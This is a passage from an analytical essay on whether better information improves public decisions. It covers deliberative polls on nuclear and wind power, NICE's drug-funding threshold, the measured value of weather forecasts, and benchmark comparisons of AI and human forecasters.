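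If a better decision is one that matches what people want once they understand the costs, the Texas decisions did fairly well. The Corpus Christi company, Central Power and Light, proposed to charge each customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm, well below what most participants had offered to pay. When critics challenged the plan, the company cited a survey taken more than a year after the poll, in which participants found the charge acceptable and thought the company might do even more. However, most of the customers who paid the charge had never spent a weekend on the subject, and some of them might have objected. Wind power became the famous result, but participants had also come to give efficiency a higher priority and renewables a lower one. The legislature partly followed their shift towards efficiency by setting new conservation goals.

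### South Korea finishes two reactors

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea promised during the 2017 election campaign to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Power Magazine, they were already about 30% complete and had reportedly cost $1.4 billion. Moon's government set up a commission to consult the public instead of cancelling them outright, and said it would respect the result. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, construction stopped for three months, which the company building the reactors expected to cost about $88 million.

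The commission surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, then invited 500 to form a panel. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, records that 478 attended the orientation and 471 stayed until the final vote in October. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook. The commission wrote the chapters on the process and the background, and each of the two sides wrote a chapter making its case.

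In the end, 59.5% of the panel voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) reports that the commission's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, said many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. Participants cited a stable power supply as a main reason, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

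The change was smaller than it looks. In the first telephone survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. Those with an opinion split 57% to 43% in favor of finishing, close to the final vote. Some people switched sides, but the totals changed mainly because undecided people made up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as everyone else.

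Moon accepted the result within days. He also asked supporters of his campaign promise to accept it, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. This is an unusually clear case of a government following a deliberative poll, because the question had two possible answers, the president had agreed in advance to respect either, and the officials who received the result could carry it out at once.

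The poll is weaker evidence that Moon acted against self-interest. Cancelling two part-built reactors would have been expensive and unpopular with the industry and the region, and the panel gave him a respectable way to drop his promise to cancel them. If the panel had voted to cancel, it would have shared the blame for the cost. Either result was useful to Moon, which may be why the government was willing to hold the poll.

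A majority of the panel (53.2%) wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the future, while 35.5% wanted the same reliance and 9.7% wanted more. This is consistent with the vote, because someone can want fewer reactors in the long run and still think it wasteful to abandon two that are nearly a third built. A yes-or-no referendum on the reactors would not have shown that distinction.

### Japan adopts a phase-out and drops it

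After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's government reviewed its energy policy and offered the public three options for 2030, under which nuclear power would supply none of the country's electricity, 15% of it, or 20 to 25%. It held several consultations in the summer of 2012, including a deliberative poll. The poll's executive committee published the results in *Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environmental Options* (2012). Its staff surveyed 6,849 people by telephone in July, and 285 completed a weekend of discussion in Tokyo in August.

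Participants scored each option from 0 to 10. The committee counted people as supporters of an option if they gave it at least 6 and scored it above the others. On that measure, support for the zero option rose from 32.6% in the telephone survey to 46.7% at the end of the weekend. Support for the 15% option fell from 16.8% to 15.4%, and support for the highest option stayed at 13.0%. The remaining participants either gave two or more options the same top score or didn't favour any.

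Officials had found the other consultations easy to discount. Nearly 90% of some 89,000 written comments called for an end to nuclear power, but campaigners had encouraged people to send them. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*, a news analysis from the time, reports that officials had also played down the anti-nuclear majority at public hearings, because people with strong views had chosen to attend. They expected the random sample in the deliberative poll to be more neutral, but it also moved toward ending nuclear power, which made it much harder to dismiss the opposition as unrepresentative.

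White (2015), in *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, reports that in September the governing Democratic Party adopted the goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, a compromise between the zero and 15% options. Ken'ichi Shimomura, an official who worked on the policy, told White that the government would have chosen 15% without the consultations and the street protests. Protest organisers had estimated weekly crowds of about 100,000 outside the prime minister's residence. Shoichi Kondo, a member of parliament who opposed nuclear power, told White that it was very difficult to say whether the consultations or the protests had mattered more. The effect of the poll alone is even harder to isolate.

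The goal began to weaken almost immediately. Industry, the governments of the United States, France and Britain, and the region that stored the country's spent nuclear fuel all objected. On 19 September the cabinet agreed only to take the new strategy "into account". The Democrats lost the election in December, and the Liberal Democrats reviewed the policy from scratch, giving the reviewers no documents from the summer's consultations. In their 2014 plan, they called nuclear power an "important base-load power source".

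Exit polls in December showed that most voters still wanted a phase-out, but other issues decided how they voted. An informed majority on one issue has little influence on an election about many. The time needed to carry out each decision also mattered. Matsui (2020) notes that Korea's poll dealt with two particular reactors as well as future policy, while Japan's dealt with a goal for 2030. Moon could restart construction in a week, but Japan's phase-out needed several governments in a row to keep a promise that only the first had made.

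### What reading did and what discussion did

Most deliberative polls survey people only twice, so they can't separate the effect of the briefing booklet from that of the meeting. The Japanese organisers surveyed participants three times, first by telephone, then on arrival after they had received the booklet, and again at the end.

| Zero-nuclear option | Telephone | On arrival | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
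| Favourite option | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.92 | 6.90 | 7.31 |

The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012) reported that support for the zero option grew as participants became better informed. The second row shows that their average opinion of it did not improve until the discussions. Before they arrived, however, the share who gave two or more options the same top score fell from 23.9% to 13.7%, which may explain why the first row suggests that reading did more than discussion. Preparing for the weekend seems to have helped people choose between the options, and talking to each other and to experts then made them like the zero option more.

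Even this is uncertain, because large weekly protests continued between the telephone survey and the meeting, and the news may have caused some of the early change. The committee also found no clear link between how much of the booklet people had read and how their choices changed. This is only weak evidence against the booklet, because about two-thirds had read all of it and only four people had read none.

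The Texas data allow another test of whether learning explains the changes. Luskin and colleagues compared people who had started with the same opinion but differed in how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The better-informed were more favourable to importing power and to using a mixture of sources, and the whole sample had also moved in that direction over the weekend. But they were less favourable to fossil fuel plants, while the whole sample had become more favourable. Knowledge made no detectable difference to views on efficiency, although opinion there had changed a great deal.

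The learning the surveys measured explains only some of the changes. The questions were few and rather basic, such as which fuel releases the most emissions, and someone could easily miss them and still understand that insulation is cheaper than a power station. Still, other influences may also have mattered, including the opinions of the people in the room. Studies of a deliberative poll of European Union citizens also disagree. In one, participants often changed their minds when others gave reasons for their views. In another, a researcher tested five explanations for the changes and found none satisfactory.

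### Who attends and who writes the briefing

The response rate was below 8%, so the Texas participants might have been quite unlike other customers. Luskin and colleagues compared them with people who gave an interview but stayed at home. The participants knew more about electricity and were less satisfied with their company, but only 6% of the comparisons on policy questions showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance alone would produce. This suggests that the participants' policy views were similar to those of the people who declined to travel, but the comparison doesn't cover the majority who never gave an interview.

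The imbalance was easier to see in Japan, where men made up 67% of the participants but 47% of the telephone sample. By the end, 60% of the women favoured the zero option, which implies that about 40% of the men did. If the sexes had attended in the same proportions as in the telephone survey, support would have been about 51% instead of 46.7%. The skew therefore reduced support for the winning option, so critics of the phase-out can't use it to dismiss the result. Younger people were scarce in both groups, and only 14 participants were in their twenties.

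A sample can also represent the wrong population. In 2020, organisers consulted residents near South Korea's Wolsong nuclear plant about adding storage for spent fuel, and 81.4% approved. The journalist Moon Chaeseok reports in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* that anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it left out the citizens of nearby Ulsan. Better sampling cannot settle such a dispute, because the two sides disagree about whom to sample.

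Texas, Korea and Japan also handled the briefing differently. Texas asked opposing interests to agree on one document, which gave each of them a chance to object to misleading claims but may have removed some of the sharper arguments. Korea let each side write its own chapter. In Japan a committee of three academics took advice from eight experts with varied views, but the government had already fixed the three options. An anti-nuclear network suspected the government of designing them to steer people towards the middle one. If so, the plan failed, because the middle option lost support over the weekend. The options also excluded an immediate end to nuclear power, which most of the written comments demanded.

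There is little evidence about how long opinions last. The follow-up survey in Corpus Christi is encouraging, but it covered a single cheap project. In Korea, Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* reports that 70% of respondents to a survey in early 2026 wanted the government to build new reactors as planned, whereas most of the 2017 panel had wanted less nuclear power. These were different people answering different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that the panel members changed their minds. But it suggests that a government can't treat an informed verdict as a permanent guide to what the public wants, especially after nine years of changes in energy prices and technology.

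### How often governments adopt citizens' proposals

The cases in Texas, Korea and Japan are famous partly because governments acted afterwards, so they can't show how often governments act on what citizens say. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) looked at this more systematically, tracing what became of 571 proposals that citizens had made through local participation schemes in Spain. Most of these schemes were not deliberative polls, and many let anyone take part, but the researchers could compare proposals that succeeded with those that failed.

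Cost was one of the strongest influences on whether authorities carried out a proposal. They were less likely to carry out proposals that were expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely to carry out those with wide support in the municipality. They were also more likely to carry out proposals that came from a well-run process or from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a budget that the authority has already set aside.

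The energy cases partly fit this pattern. The Texas wind charge was small, and a governor already favoured wind power. Japan's phase-out was expensive and overturned decades of policy. Korea's panel contradicted the president's promise, but it recommended finishing a project already under way. Similarly, American cities were much more likely to keep better wording for a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. Citizens' recommendations may therefore have the most influence when the government has a budget and someone ready to do the work.

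Authorities can act in good faith when they adopt only some of the citizens' proposals. For example, a council may reject a swimming pool because it can't afford one. But if authorities adopt only the proposals they already liked, participation changes a policy's appearance more than its content. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know what officials intended before they heard from the citizens.

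### Citizen forums on AI

Technology companies have begun to sponsor similar exercises. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss online how AI chatbots should behave. By the end, majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, and to act in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it.

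Meta's assistant later began remembering details from earlier conversations. This was in line with the participants' views, but it is poor evidence that the forum influenced Meta, because OpenAI had already begun testing such a feature in ChatGPT and Meta had commercial reasons to match it. The condition that users must know about this is a better test of influence, because meeting it properly might put some of them off. Researchers could compare the notices Meta planned before the forum with those it used afterwards, if the company released them.

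In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases on a user's behalf. The forum was for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and had participants from the United States and India. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to choose flattering questions, but each company can also more easily leave it to the others to respond to the results.

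AI companies are under less pressure to respond than the Texas utilities were. Those utilities had to report on their polls to a regulator who had power over their plans and had watched some of the discussions in person. An AI company can hold a forum, publish the results and ignore the inconvenient ones without explaining why. One remedy would be to announce in advance which product decision the forum will inform and what result would change that decision, much as Moon did with the reactors.

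## When information shaped the decision, was the result better?

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether officials used information or changed a decision because of it, not whether the results were better. Researchers have studied the results in two other fields. In health technology assessment, an official body estimates how much a treatment improves patients' health and what it costs, and a rule turns that estimate into a funding decision. In weather forecasting, economists have measured the deaths and damage that follow when a forecast is wrong. Better forecasts have clearly helped, but funding drugs on the basis of these assessments may have left the population less healthy than spending the money in other ways would have.

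### How NICE decides

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which new drugs to pay for. The government set it up in 1999, when a patient's access to a drug could depend on where they lived. The law requires the NHS to fund the drugs NICE recommends, so its findings rarely go unused, unlike those of the American intelligence market.

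NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year at half of full health counts as 0.5, and death counts as 0. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for three years at 0.5, for a total of 1.5 QALYs. A new drug gives them a fourth year at the same level, which raises the total to 2 QALYs, and costs £12,000 more per patient.

**Cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £12,000 ÷ 0.5 = £24,000**

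NICE's committees compare this figure with a threshold. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes the rule that applied until April 2026. A drug that cost less than £20,000 per QALY counted as good value. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered factors such as how uncertain the estimate was and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, the drug did not count as cost-effective, although from 2009 NICE accepted up to about £50,000 for some treatments at the end of life.

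The figures are less reliable than they look, because much of the estimate comes from a model. NICE wants the costs and benefits over a patient's lifetime, but trials of new drugs usually last a few years at most.

### What else the money could have bought

If the NHS has a fixed budget, £12,000 spent on a new drug is £12,000 less for nurses, scans or older drugs. In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimated how much health the NHS gave up by paying for new drugs. They assumed that existing services produce one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for every £15,000 spent, as the health department does. That figure comes from studies of how health outcomes vary with spending across local health systems.

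**Net health effect = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ £15,000)**

For the drug in the example, this is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Each patient who takes it gains 0.5 QALYs, and other patients, whom nobody can identify, lose 0.8 between them.

Naci and colleagues applied this calculation to 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, in 339 separate appraisals. They used sales data to estimate that 19.8 million patients had received the drugs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The drugs produced about 3.75 million QALYs, while the same money would have produced about 5 million if spent on existing services, a net loss to the population of about 1.25 million. The net effect was negative for 69% of the appraisals. Cancer drugs had the largest net loss, at 870,000 QALYs, while drugs against infections produced a net gain.

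The loss depends heavily on the £15,000. Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million gives an average cost of about £20,000 per QALY, so the drugs did harm overall only if existing services could produce a QALY for less than that:

| Cost of a QALY from existing services | QALYs given up | Net effect of the new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 5.8 million | −2.0 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
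| £20,000 | 3.8 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a critique of this kind of calculation, points out that the £15,000 comes from a model and that nobody observes the lost health. The published estimates it cites, from about £6,000 to £13,000, would imply a larger loss. Its better argument is that NHS managers who expect a cost might cut their least useful services instead of average ones. If those services cost £30,000 per QALY, the new drugs were a good buy.

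Prices are another weakness of the calculation. Drug prices often fall by more than 90% once a patent expires and other companies can make copies. Only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies by 2020, when the calculation ends, so it includes a drug approved in 2018 only at its high early price. Naci and colleagues tested a 90% price cut for the drugs that did have copies, and the total stayed negative, but that test leaves out savings after 2020. The drug industry's reply, ABPI's *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, notes that companies repay the NHS when spending on branded medicines grows beyond an agreed rate. Naci and colleagues left out these rebates, saying they were fairly low in this period.

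Other errors may have the opposite effect. Most cancer drugs have not been proven to extend survival by the time NICE assesses them, so the models may overstate their benefits. When a committee had no single preferred estimate, the researchers used the most favourable one. James Lomas, one of the researchers, had helped to produce the evidence behind the £15,000 figure, so the study isn't an independent check on it.

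### A sound estimate and a wrong cut-off

If the £15,000 is roughly right, NICE's problem was its threshold rather than a lack of information about the drugs. It had estimated their costs and benefits in detail, then compared them with a threshold that, according to Naci and colleagues, never had an empirical basis. The regulator in the earlier example could make the same mistake if it set its limit for the chance of harm at 18% instead of 14%. Without a test, it would still correctly delay. But a pass on the 55% test, which lowers the chance of harm to 17%, would lead it to approve and lose on average. The test would therefore leave the regulator worse off, even though it interpreted the result correctly.

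Naci and colleagues compared the drugs with other uses of the money, not with what the NHS would have bought if nobody had assessed them, so their study doesn't show that England would have been healthier without NICE. Companies often gave NICE confidential discounts during an appraisal, and without the appraisals the NHS might have paid more for the same drugs.

Some of the loss was also deliberate. In 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer, which cost £43,206 per QALY gained. If the NHS could gain a QALY for every £15,000 spent elsewhere, it gave up 2.88 QALYs for each one it gained. A committee might defend this on the grounds that dying people have a stronger claim to help. Naci and colleagues reply that surveys have found no public support for this priority, and that the patients who lose out may be just as ill.

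In April 2026 the government raised the threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000, moving it further from £15,000. Ahmed (2026), a health minister, told parliament in *Medical Treatments* that the rise was in line with Britain's trade deal with the United States. The £24,000 drug would now pass easily on the same evidence. For drugs that had failed under the old limits but might pass under the new ones, NICE planned to pause its guidance and then add £5,000 to the highest cost the committee would accept. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it assessed, and it expects the change to add three to five recommendations a year.

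BMJ Group (2026) reports an analysis by Cross, Claxton and Hill, who estimate that the whole deal, including smaller industry rebates and new spending targets, could cause 229,000 deaths by 2036 if the money comes out of other NHS care. According to the critique, their analysis gives no value to the health the extra medicines would produce, and the same method would attribute more than 100,000 deaths to recent pay rises for hospital doctors. That is a good reason to distrust the death toll, but it isn't evidence that the higher threshold improves health. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the industry's own early estimate, which counts patients who may gain but not those who may lose.

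The government may have judged that tariff-free exports and investment were worth some lost health. But it hasn't published its assessment of the deal's costs, so outsiders can't tell what loss it expected. The appraisals are still technical and rule-bound, but interests influenced the threshold, a political decision that affects every later appraisal.

### Hurricanes and heat

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) observe in *Fatal Errors* that governments have run large information programmes for decades, yet evidence that these produce substantial value is "surprisingly rare". Weather forecasts are a good place to look for such evidence because forecast errors vary in size across otherwise similar days.

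*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022. Molina and Rudik reconstructed the official forecasts for each county one to three days ahead, then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. If forecasts didn't affect what people did, the damage in these counties would not depend on the forecast errors.

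When the forecast wind speed was too low by 10 metres a second (about 22 miles an hour), a county suffered $220 million more damage and needed $20 million more in federal money for recovery. This is probably partly because officials prepare less when they expect a weaker storm. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for measures such as evacuations and temporary flood barriers. The $36 million figure is less certain because the records don't give dates, so some of the spending may have come after the storm.

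Congress funded better hurricane forecasts after the disastrous seasons of 2004 and 2005, which included Hurricane Katrina. Before the new programme began in 2007, the average error in wind speed forecasts was shrinking by about 0.4% a year. Afterwards it shrank by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvement since 2007 has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme cost about $250 million from 2009 to 2019. Some of the improvement might have happened without it, but even if the programme produced only a tenth of the savings, two hurricanes would be enough to cover that cost. The agency that runs the programme funded the study, which is a reason for some caution, but the estimated savings are far larger than the programme's cost.

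Shrader and colleagues matched next-day temperature forecasts with every recorded death in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017. When a day turned out more extreme than forecast, more people died than on equally hot or cold days with an accurate forecast. When the forecast was too extreme, deaths did not fall to offset that increase, so smaller errors mean fewer deaths overall. They project that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year.

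The projection is more believable because people's electricity use and the way they spend their time both change with the forecast, as they should if people act on it, and because surprise heat was deadlier than heat that forecasters had predicted. After allowing for the cost of the precautions people take, Shrader and colleagues put the benefit of the more accurate forecasts at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value they placed on the lives saved.

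### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Both American studies rely on errors that occurred naturally. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, a state in southern India. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will start. A late start shortens the season, and a delay of three weeks has historically cut cotton yields by 7% to 11.5%. Farmers' guesses about the start date differed by up to four weeks.

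In May 2022 the researchers gave about 500 households in 100 villages a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the forecast was that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29 June. Another 100 villages got no forecast, and the researchers offered insurance in the remaining 50.

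The forecast was for an average year, which was good news to farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news to those who had expected an early one. Compared with similar farmers who got no forecast, those with good news planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a crop for sale, while those with bad news planted 22% less land. Farmers who had already expected an average year changed nothing. The farmers used information as the optimistic view says people should, unlike the American cities, which dropped most of their successful new letters.

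The forecast also seems to have made the farmers better off. Their households ate 7% more food per person by value, and a combined index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, though both results are only just statistically significant. Farm profits changed less than the changes in planting would suggest, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits followed planting more closely.

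The forecast was right that year, so the trial's result is probably higher than the average benefit over many years. Tests against past decades suggest that the forecast is right about 73% of the time. A farmer who plants more land and then gets a late monsoon would lose from the extra planting. If a wrong forecast did as much harm as a right one does good, the average benefit would be 73% − 27% = 46% of what the trial found. Only a trial over several years, including some with wrong forecasts, could measure the average benefit properly.

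The trial also satisfied the conditions Cash and colleagues set out. The forecast gave the date farmers needed, about 40 days ahead, and came through a research institute they had reason to trust. The national weather service's long-range forecast was for the monsoon's start in Kerala, another state, which has little to do with when it starts in Telangana. But because every farmer in the forecast group got an accurate forecast in a useful form, the trial can't show how much the accuracy and the form each contributed.

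### Four conditions

The weather studies share four features that help explain their results. NICE has some of these features, but a government making a one-time decision about a new technology, such as whether to license the first reactor of a new type, may have almost none.

| | Weather forecasts | NICE's appraisals | One-off technology decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | Every day, storm or season | About 70 recommendations a year | Rarely |
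| Quick feedback | Days to months | Slow, and partly impossible | Often years or decades |
| Agreed goal | Mostly | Partly | Sometimes |
| Known response | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Information can be worth having for a single decision, as it was for the regulator with the 90% test, but that regulator knew how often the test was wrong. Researchers could estimate that the monsoon forecast is right 73% of the time because they had 50 years of monsoons to check it against. There is no such record for a new type of reactor, so a minister deciding whether to license one has to guess how far to trust the experts' estimate of its risks.

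The forecasters differ from NICE most in the feedback they get. A forecaster who underestimates a hurricane finds out within three days. NICE can't see the patients who went without care because the money went elsewhere, which may be one reason the threshold stayed the same for 26 years. Even visible outcomes can be hard to interpret. In 2008 NICE advised against routinely giving antibiotics before dental work to prevent endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. According to *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions*, prescribing in England had fallen by 91% within a decade and hospital admissions for the infection had risen by 69%. The advice may have done harm, but in Scotland prescribing fell by 84% and admissions rose by only 24%, so the drop in prescribing is unlikely to explain the whole English increase.

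Goals are usually clearer in decisions about weather than in decisions about technology. Nearly everyone wants hurricanes to do less damage, and a farmer who misjudges the monsoon bears the loss. But a minister who licenses a reactor may gain from the announcement and be out of office before the results arrive, and voters may disagree about whether cheaper electricity is worth a small risk of an accident. The goal of a technology decision is clearer when everyone wants to avoid the same disaster, as in the German study of blackouts.

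The weather studies also involve simple responses that people already know, such as leaving the coast, staying out of the heat or planting less. Delaying a licence is just as simple, but a government that wants to go ahead safely may not know which precautions would work on a machine nobody has run before.

The pattern may partly reflect the fact that these four conditions also make outcomes easier to measure. Researchers can study a set of 31 hurricanes, but they have no comparable set of first reactors. Information may well improve one-off decisions too, even if no one can prove it.

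Governments can create some of the missing conditions by dividing a large decision into smaller ones. For example, a regulator could license one reactor for five years and publish its safety record before considering more. The record would reveal common faults, but little about rare, serious accidents. A reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 99.5% chance of going five years without one. If the risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be 95%, so a clean record would hardly help the regulator tell a safe design from a dangerous one.

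## What AI advisers are expected to change, and what tests of them show

Supporters of AI advisers hope to give officials analysis, forecasts or recommendations within minutes, from systems whose accuracy has been measured on thousands of earlier questions. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on ordinary short-range questions. Researchers know much less about whether officials make better decisions with help from AI.

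### The case for AI advisers

Lukas Finnveden sets out much of the case for AI advisers in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Software costs almost nothing to copy, so every committee could have its own AI analyst. Researchers can also control what an AI system has read, give it the same question many times using different methods of reasoning, and see which method produces the most accurate answers. They can't do this with human experts, who can't forget what they already know.

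In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) makes a similar argument. Qureshi expects advanced AI to force governments to make decisions in months that once took years, and thinks AI tools could help them keep up. Some tools would check facts or forecast the effects of policies. Others would help opponents agree, for example by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing a deal. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* proposes having many AIs work together to produce reliable probabilities as a free public service.

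AI could most directly make advice faster and cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment needed one to two years and about $500,000 for a full study. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes buying an AI forecast of whether a research initiative would halve the frequency of colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the office also spent its money on panels and reviewers, which helped persuade both parties that its work was fair.

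AI advice could also be better tailored to the decisions officials face. Czech Priorities struggled to attract human forecasters to the specialised questions that were most useful to ministries, but an AI forecaster doesn't need to find a question interesting to work on it. An official who wouldn't read a 300-page report could ask for two paragraphs on how a bill would affect one region, then ask a follow-up question an hour before the vote.

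AI advisers may also be easier to score than human experts. Analysts in the American intelligence agencies had reason to fear a system that recorded their mistakes. Forethought points out that AI developers already measure their systems' performance numerically, so nobody has to persuade a senior expert to be tested.

### What faster advice would not fix

Qureshi believes that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation rather than malice. Even if that is true, many of the failures described so far would still happen with better advice. Neither the committee chair with a bus factory in the district nor the American cities that dropped successful new letters acted out of malice, and the cities already had timely, relevant evidence.

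Cheap analysis might make some disputes worse. Sarewitz argued that opponents in a complex controversy can each find true facts that support their side. When a study costs $8, any lobbyist can commission a hundred and publish the most convenient one. A legislature would then need help choosing between studies more than it would need another study.

Forethought accepts that political and self-serving pressures distort people's beliefs and won't disappear automatically. It suggests setting up AI advisers before people know what the advisers will tell them. People who believe they are right should expect an accurate adviser to support them, so they may agree to one at that stage but oppose it after an unwelcome answer. Forethought also suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions, or check whether other agencies were using it honestly. Congress closed the Office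 of Technology Assessment even though its board was divided equally between the parties, so a non-partisan design would not guarantee such an agency's survival.

Companies will probably build some of these tools without encouragement, because traders will pay for good forecasts. Qureshi sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things. If so, the best AI advice may reach banks before environment ministries.

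### AI forecasters against the best humans

In the newest comparison, from the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

On a yes-or-no question, the points come from the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means more than 99% as much. The bots' average scores were:

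| Season | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring contest used 99 shared questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A typical question from the bots' tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in three months. The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but when the bots won, their margins tended to be larger. Nine of the ten Pros individually finished above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier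 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

A second test, ForecastBench, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs it on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

- Superforecasters: 68.9
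- Best specialised AI systems: 68.8
- Ordinary people: 62.8
- Language models with no special tuning: just over 61

The scale is a transformed Brier score:

**Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)**

A score of 68.9 therefore corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. That is much better than guessing but leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

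In October 2025 the best model was less accurate than superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026 (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 it had reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

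Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was unfair. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The AI systems answered different questions two years later, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare the scores. The institute itself warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

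This objection largely doesn't apply to Metaculus's results, because its Pros and bots faced the same questions in the same season and the organisers combined the Pros' forecasts into a team forecast. In July, Good Judgment still cited a Metaculus summary in which the Pros led "by a large margin", but the results of the 2026 seasons have made that summary out of date. The Pros may also have used AI, which would make the bots' result more impressive as a comparison with unaided people.

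A stronger objection is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from public prediction platforms, and the prompts for many models include the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices supplied and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

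Those basic models had no access to news, so the figure of 51.5 understates what a full system could do alone. But a test at the *Financial Times* also suggests that AI forecasts may depend on market prices. An AI system forecast American interest rate decisions as well as the market did, but according to its written reasoning for one decision, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Ministers' questions seldom have a market price to copy, so ministries should test AI advisers on questions that no market has priced.

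### The forecasts that policy needs

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a new benchmark was under way.

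Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a ministry will soon see safety tests on a new reactor. There is a 70% chance that the tests will go well, in which case the chance of a serious fault within five years is 2%. If they go badly, it is 12%. Everyone expects the ministry to license the reactor only after good tests. An adviser who is asked, "If the ministry licenses the reactor, how likely is a serious fault?" should answer 2%. But a minister who took this as a reason to license the reactor at once, without waiting for the tests, would face a different risk:

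**0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%**

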